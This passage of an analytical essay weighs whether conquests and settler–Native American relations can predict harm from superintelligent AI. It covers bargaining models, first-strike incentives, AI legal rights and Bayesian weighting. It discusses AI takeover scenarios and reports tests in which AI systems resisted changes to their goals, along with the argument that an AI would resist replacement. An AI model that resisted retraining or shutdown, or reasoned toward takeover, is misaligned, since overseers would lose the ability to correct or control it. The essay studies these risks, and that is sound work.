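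Two coders should therefore judge each case separately and publish their disagreements. Fazal and a colleague are doing this for a random half of the wars in a civil war dataset. Butcher and Griffiths flag ambiguous codings, and for some variables they warn that a zero means only that they found no evidence. A class of encounters would need the same warning, because "no recorded deaths" could mean that a people was left in peace or that nobody survived to report what happened.

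## How much weight the class can carry for AI

If researchers built the class and found that the weaker party usually fared badly under every version of their rules, the finding would still be about encounters between human groups. A superintelligence would be further ahead of humanity than any conqueror was ahead of the people he attacked, so applying the class to it would mean extrapolating beyond the range of the data.

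### The "all the more so" argument

Some writers treat the larger gap as a reason for greater confidence. They reason that conquerors won with a small advantage and AI would have a larger one, so humans would fare even worse than the conquered peoples did. This *a fortiori* ("all the more so") argument appears in the catalogue of thirteen dangers, based on the conquests it lists.

The argument needs a premise that its users rarely state, which is that harm to the weaker party rises steadily with the capability gap. The premise seems obvious because the ability to do harm does rise with the gap. But the outcome also depends on whether the stronger party uses that ability:

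chance of harm = chance that it can do harm × chance that it does, if it can.

The first factor (the probability of winning) is 1 once the stronger party is certain to win, and a wider gap cannot raise it. Better weapons would have improved Cortés's odds because he could have lost, but more capability would not improve the odds of a superintelligence that could already defeat everyone. The outcome would then depend on what the superintelligence wanted and what it would have to give up to get it.

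A wider gap can raise or lower the second factor. It makes taking things from the weaker party easier, but it also makes the weaker party less of a threat and easier to avoid. One critic of AI-risk arguments points out that people could probably wipe out most jellyfish if they cared enough, but swimmers find it easier to keep away from them. Better technology would make both options easier, so it would not determine which one people chose. Not knowing which effect is larger is no reason to think they cancel out, so the example does not justify the critic's conclusion that catastrophe should be no more common between AI and humans than between unequal parties in the past. A stronger party can also destroy a weaker one without wanting anything from it, as people have done to many rainforest species by clearing the forest.

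Groups also harm each other when the gap between them is small. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* (Benson, 2006) describes a massacre around 1325 at Crow Creek, in what is now South Dakota. Siouan attackers apparently killed about 500 Caddoan villagers, and archaeologists have found the remains of at least 486 people. Both groups farmed and built fortified villages, so the gap between them was probably modest. They competed for river-valley farmland as the climate became colder and drier.

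### Settlers and Native Americans as the gap widened

The premise is easier to test where the same two sides met repeatedly while their relative power changed. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, studied relations between Native Americans and white settlers, who could either fight over land or negotiate for it. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which warfare became the main way of settling disputes. According to the journalist John Tierney's account of the counts, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and battles soared after the Civil War while treaties ceased.

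Anderson and McChesney explain the change by comparing the costs of the two options. Benson, who applies their model to wars between tribes, sets out the calculation in words. In symbols, the two sides' total gain from negotiating instead of fighting over a piece of land is

(F₁ + F₂) − (N₁ + N₂) − (V₁ − L₂).

F is each side's cost of fighting and N its cost of negotiating. V₁ is the value to side 1 of the land it would win in a fight, and L₂ is the value of that land to side 2. (Benson's wording adds V₁, but his conclusions require subtracting it.) If the total is positive, some deal exists that both sides prefer to war. The total shrinks when F falls or N rises for either side.

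Suppose a tract of land is worth 30 to both settlers and a tribe. If they fight, each expects to end up with half of it and to lose 10 in the process. Negotiating costs each side 2. Fighting is worth 15 − 10 = 5 to each, so each will accept any deal that gives it land worth at least 7. The tribe can keep land worth anywhere from 7 to 23. Now suppose an army arrives to fight for the settlers, who expect to win land worth 27 at a cost of 1. They will refuse any deal that gives them land worth less than 28. The total gain from negotiating has fallen from 16 to 7 but is still positive, so the two sides may well sign a treaty, but the tribe will keep land worth no more than 2.

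A wider gap can therefore harm the weaker party without causing a war. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992) tested this on treaties between tribes and the US government and concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid for land. Later work by economic historians supports this. Between 1790 and 1871, land was more likely to pass to the United States in a given decade if the neighbouring county had more settlers, even when their numbers were low. An index based on the wording of the agreements also shows that terms became harsher over the nineteenth century.

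This is fairly good evidence that harm rose with the gap in this part of history. It would be stronger if only the gap had changed, but The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* lists other changes that Anderson and McChesney consider important. Tribes in the east were mostly farmers with clear land rights that other tribes respected, which made it easy to establish who could sell what. The Plains tribes followed bison herds, and their claims were harder to define and enforce.

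The rise of a standing army also changed who bore the burden of war and who benefited from it. Settlers who once had to fight for land themselves could leave the fighting to federal troops. Anderson and McChesney, quoted in *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, write that a standing army creates a "class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare". This would make war more likely even if the army were no stronger than the militias it replaced. However, Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative and *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* place its rise after the Civil War. If the later date is right, the army cannot explain why battles already outnumbered treaties in the two decades before the Civil War.

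Outcomes also varied between groups that faced the same government at the same time. In the 1830s the Cherokee held productive farmland in Georgia, and prospectors had found gold on part of it. The army marched the Cherokee to Oklahoma. Officials also urged the Native communities of Michigan to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living in Michigan on reservations or on land they had bought, probably because the climate made settlers want the land less. The gap in military power was enormous in both places, so the difference in outcomes seems to have come mostly from what the stronger party wanted.

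The ratio of battles to treaties is a poor measure of harm. The government removed the Cherokee under a treaty signed by a small group without the nation's authority, yet that treaty would count as a peaceful settlement. Large battles ended around 1890, when the tribes could no longer fight. Violence between the two sides thus rose and then fell as the gap widened, but the tribes' loss of land and self-rule did not reverse. The "all the more so" argument fits this loss much better than it fits the violence.

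### Two curves that part

Even a perfect record of such encounters would not show what happens at much larger gaps. Suppose researchers could measure the gap on a single scale, where past encounters ranged from 1 to 4 and a superintelligence would score 10 or 20. They might fit either of two invented curves to the share of encounters that ended badly for the weaker party.

| Capability gap | Curve A | Curve B |
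|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 4 | 86% | 85% |
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 11% |

Curve A is 1 − e^(−g/2), where g is the gap. It represents a stronger party whose ability to do harm grows with the gap while its motives stay the same. Curve B multiplies Curve A by 1 / (1 + (g/12)⁴), which stays close to 1 at small gaps and falls towards zero at large ones. It represents a stronger party that loses interest in the weaker one once the weaker one has nothing it needs and poses no threat.

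The curves never differ by more than about one percentage point within the historical range. Researchers would need more than 8,000 encounters with a gap of 4 to have an 80 per cent chance of telling the curves apart with a standard statistical test. No dataset of encounters between peoples is anywhere near that large, so the choice between a forecast of near-certain disaster and one of probable safety would have to rest on an argument about motives.

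A single scale also can't measure the gap between two sides. Cortés had better weapons than the Aztecs but far fewer people and little knowledge of the country. Arreguin-Toft's formula would give an AI without soldiers a score of zero, as it does the Moriori. Current AI systems are better than human experts at some tasks and worse at others, so even today's gap can't be reduced to one number. A system might be far ahead in research and still need people to repair its power supply, and no past encounter combined strengths and weaknesses in that way.

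Freitas-Groff's class of newly capable species includes much larger gaps, but it does so by dropping the assumption that both parties are human.

### Which differences matter, and in which direction

Saying only that AI is different does not show which curve is closer to the truth. The argument also has to give a reason to expect more or less harm from each difference.

AI differs most clearly from past conquerors in what it might want. American settlers wanted land, and the Spaniards in Mexico wanted labour as well. An AI might not want land to farm, which would remove the motive that did the most damage in Georgia. But it might also have no use for workers, and conquerors who needed workers had a reason to keep some of the conquered alive. Jones's argument that strong countries prefer trade to conquest depends on the weaker country's people being productive, so it too would be weaker if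 an AI had no use for human workers. An AI with no interest in farming might still take agricultural land, which covers about a third of the world's land, if it wanted energy and materials for some other purpose. This difference in motives makes the outcome harder to predict, and it is unclear whether it makes harm less likely.

Conquerors also shared a psychology with the people they conquered. They could feel shame or pity, marry into local families or change their religion. An AI may have no such feelings to appeal to, which is a reason to expect more harm. But shame often failed to restrain people, so how much more harm to expect is debatable. The Moriori's refusal to kill, for example, did not stop the invaders from killing them. Some human motives that an AI might lack also made matters worse. Tierney notes that officers like Custer who wanted promotion and glory needed battles to get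 them.

Disease, by contrast, is a reason to think the historical rate is too high for AI, because epidemics caused many of the deaths in the Americas and software does not infect people. If 45 of 50 encounters ended badly, and 15 of the 45 would have ended well without an epidemic, then the rate relevant to AI is 60 per cent instead of 90. This assumes that an AI would not use disease as a weapon, but *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lists bioterrorism, along with cyberattacks and lethal drones, among the means that an AI with harmful goals might have.

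At first, an AI would probably depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, so killing them too soon would cut off its own supplies. History suggests that this protection can be temporary. Cortés depended on the Tlaxcalans to take Tenochtitlan, but within fifty years they were subjects of Spain. English merchants in India needed a governor's permission to trade, but later acquired their own army and tax base. Dependence protects people only until the stronger party finds a substitute, and a capable AI might work hard to find one.

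The most important difference may be that humans build and train AI systems. No conquered people ever chose its conquerors' goals, tested the conquerors in advance or had the power to switch them off. This is a good reason to expect less harm from AI, if training works. Salib and Goldstein maintain that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people want. They add that the power to retrain a system could itself cause conflict. For example, if an AI's goals overlap with a company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. Replacement would prevent the first AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. They cite tests in which existing systems resisted attempts to change their goals.

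There may also be many AIs, with different makers and different aims. Rivalry between strong parties has sometimes helped weak ones. The early United States treated Native nations with some care because those nations could ally with a European power. Their position had already weakened in 1763, when France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi. But rival European states also divided Africa among themselves, and Fazal found that buffer states between two rivals were more likely than other states to lose their independence. Rivalry helps a weak party if the rivals need its help, but harms it if they only want to stop each other from controlling it.

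Several of the reassuring differences would protect people less as the capability gap between them and AI widened. People can retrain a system only while it can't stop them, and it needs their power stations only until it can run its own. This gives some support to Curve A, but it doesn't show whether a very powerful AI would still have a motive for harm.

### Would an AI bargain?

The raid-or-trade model raises the disputed question of whether AIs would rather make deals with people than fight them. Matthew Barnett, who criticised Kokotajlo's account of Cortés, argues that they would. In his view, an AI considering a takeover would compare it with growing rich within a system of compromise, trade and law. War destroys resources, and the AI might lose. If humans were too weak to threaten it, it would gain little by defeating them.

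Barnett also doubts that any AI could take over alone. He points out that wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses are all very unequally distributed, but one party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within fifty years at perhaps 10 per cent. He has since put the chance that misaligned AI would directly cause human extinction at about 5 per cent, if AI transforms the world this century.

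One of Barnett's critics raised the reference-class problem again by asking why he had left out the distribution of power among biological species, where a single species dominates. Another objection is that a fifty-year setback from a war might seem trivial to an AI if winning gave it the resources of the solar system. A misaligned AI might also expect people to replace it soon with a better-aligned one, so it would have to use any advantage quickly. Barnett considers this last problem more serious than the usual arguments for a sudden takeover. He thinks giving AIs legal rights could reduce their motive to revolt.

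His picture of the future has a discouraging historical precedent. He expects the laws that govern AIs to descend from present institutions, so that people keep their property even after becoming relatively powerless. American law developed continuously in the nineteenth century, and it protected settlers' property well. In 1790 Congress treated Native nations as owners whose land could change hands only by public treaty. In 1823 the Supreme Court described them as rightful occupants who could not sell to whomever they pleased. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with them. A legal system can continue without a break while the stronger party rewrites the parts that protect the weaker one. Humans would start with the advantage of having written the laws, but they would need some way to prevent later amendments.

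The philosopher Simon Goldstein accepts that war is wasteful and asks why it happens anyway. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources and each compares a peaceful share with what it expects from fighting. Suppose the pot is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10. If both agree that the AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects 40 from war, and an even split is better for both. If each side instead believes it has a 70 per cent chance, each demands at least 60, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has ever fought a war against an AI.

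Deals can also fail when power is shifting. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight this year and will have an 80 per cent chance next year. Humans expect 60 from fighting now. Next year the AI will accept no less than 70, which leaves humans at most 30. It could promise to accept less, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Humans might therefore attack first, and an AI that foresaw this might attack before they did.

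The United States often broke its promises to Native Americans as it grew more powerful. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* recounts that the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851 for $1,410,000, about six cents an acre, and that the government failed to pay as agreed. After a crop failure in 1862, they tried to take the land back by force and lost. Also in 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California signed eighteen treaties that would have left them about 8.5 million acres. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation.

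Goldstein's remaining cause of war is the lack of natural stopping points. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities or to fight only within certain borders, because both sides have cities and borders. An AI may have neither, so it is unclear what the two sides would agree to spare. He proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and perhaps giving AIs territory or a place in democratic politics. All of this assumes that people can negotiate with an AI. Some critics expect a disaster more like a hurricane, and bargaining theory would then be of little use.

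Salib and Goldstein look for a remedy in private law. AI systems are currently property, so their owners may switch them off or change them at will. Humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would prefer peace. Imposing legal duties on AIs would not help much, because an AI that already expects its owners to shut it down has little more to fear from punishment. A right not to be shut down would not be enough either, because it would benefit AIs only at people's expense, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew stronger.

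They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI and humanity could not rely on a contract to spare each other, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But courts could enforce billions of small exchanges, such as people providing computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace.

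The argument depends on how much the AI gains from trade. Suppose it could seize human assets worth 50 to it, trade brings it 10 a year, and after each year there is a 90 per cent chance that trade continues. Trade is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 in total, so peace is the better choice. If new technology reduces the annual gain to 2, trade is worth only 20, and the AI does better by seizing the assets.

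Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect. Even if AIs outperform humans at everything, humans may keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that they give up less than an AI would by doing them. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 100 units of research or 10 units of nursing, while a person can produce 1 unit of either. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each unit of nursing, while the person gives up only 1. Both gain if the AI buys each unit of nursing for 5 units of research. This shows that trade benefits both sides, but not that people would earn enough to live on or that trading with them would be worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that these rights are "not a panacea".

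A critic of Barnett replied in 2026 that even a successful negotiation could leave humanity much worse off than now. The critic argues that an AI that could exterminate people would never give them more than it would lose by exterminating them. That loss might be small, because destroying food supplies or spreading a pathogen would take far fewer resources than supporting billions of people for decades. Barnett had suggested that humanity might live well on a very small share, such as 0.01 per cent, of a much richer world. The critic objects that people would need far more than that share of present resources while the economy was still growing. The critic estimates that humanity would need over 5 per cent of the world's land even at the population density of Bangladesh.

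Wood found that the price of Native land fell as the buyer's power to take it rose, which supports the critic on the main point. A forecast that AIs will prefer bargains to war could be correct and still describe a bad outcome, so people who cite the prevalence of trade as reassurance also need to know the terms.

### Counting each case as a fraction

Someone who finds the human cases relevant but imperfect needs a way to give them partial weight. Statisticians sometimes handle old data from a somewhat different population with a power prior, which counts each old case as a fraction *a* of a new one, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full).

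The calculation starts with a prior, like the one Freitas-Groff used for inventions. Beta(1, 9) works as if the forecaster had already seen one bad outcome and nine good ones, so it gives a 10 per cent chance of a bad outcome. Beta(1, 1) works as if the forecaster had seen one of each and gives 50 per cent. Now suppose that a fair class contains 50 encounters and that 45 ended badly. Starting from Beta(α, β), the new estimate is

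(α + 45a) / (α + β + 50a).

All these numbers are illustrative, including the 45 bad outcomes.

| Weight of each case (*a*) | The 50 cases count as | Estimate from Beta(1, 9) | Estimate from Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cases | 77% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 5 cases | 37% | 79% |
| 0.02 | 1 case | 17% | 63% |
| 0 | No cases | 10% | 50% |

Two people who agree about every encounter in the class can therefore give estimates of 17 and 88 per cent. The two priors lead to fairly similar answers if all 50 cases count in full, but each person's answer stays close to their prior if the 50 cases count as one.

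The estimate also depends far more on the judgement of similarity than on most disputes about history. Suppose a forecaster uses a Beta(1, 9) prior and a weight of 0.1. If historians persuade the forecaster that five of the 45 bad outcomes were actually good, the estimate falls from 37 to 33 per cent. If someone instead persuades the forecaster to give the human cases full weight, it rises from 37 to 77 per cent.

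Historical data cannot supply the right value of *a*. In medicine, a researcher can compare an old trial with the first results of a new one and give the old trial less weight if the two disagree. There are no first results for superintelligence, so the forecaster has to choose *a* by considering the differences between AI and human conquerors, and reasonable people will disagree about those.

A forecaster can make the choice less arbitrary by giving different weights to different kinds of encounter. Suppose that epidemics dominated 22 of the 50 encounters, and that 20 of those 22 ended badly. A forecaster who considers disease mostly irrelevant to AI might give those 22 a weight of 0.02 and the other 28 a weight of 0.1. Starting from Beta(1, 9), the estimate is then 29 per cent instead of 37. The two epidemic encounters that ended well must get the same low weight as the 20 that ended badly,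 because otherwise the forecaster would be selecting on the outcome.

The power prior works poorly when a forecaster doubts that AI belongs with the human cases at all. Even at a weight of 0.02, a class of 5,000 encounters would count as 100 cases and overwhelm either prior, but a hundred times as many human encounters would not make AI any more like a human conqueror. A forecaster with this doubt should instead estimate the chance that the class applies. Suppose the chance is 30 per cent, and the forecaster keeps the original 10 per cent estimate of disaster if it does not. With 50 encounters, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 77 + 0.7 × 10, or about 30 per cent. With 5,000 encounters and the same share of bad outcomes, the estimate rises only to 34 per cent. Evidence about AI systems themselves, such as whether they keep small bargains when they could profit by breaking them, could change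 the estimate much more.
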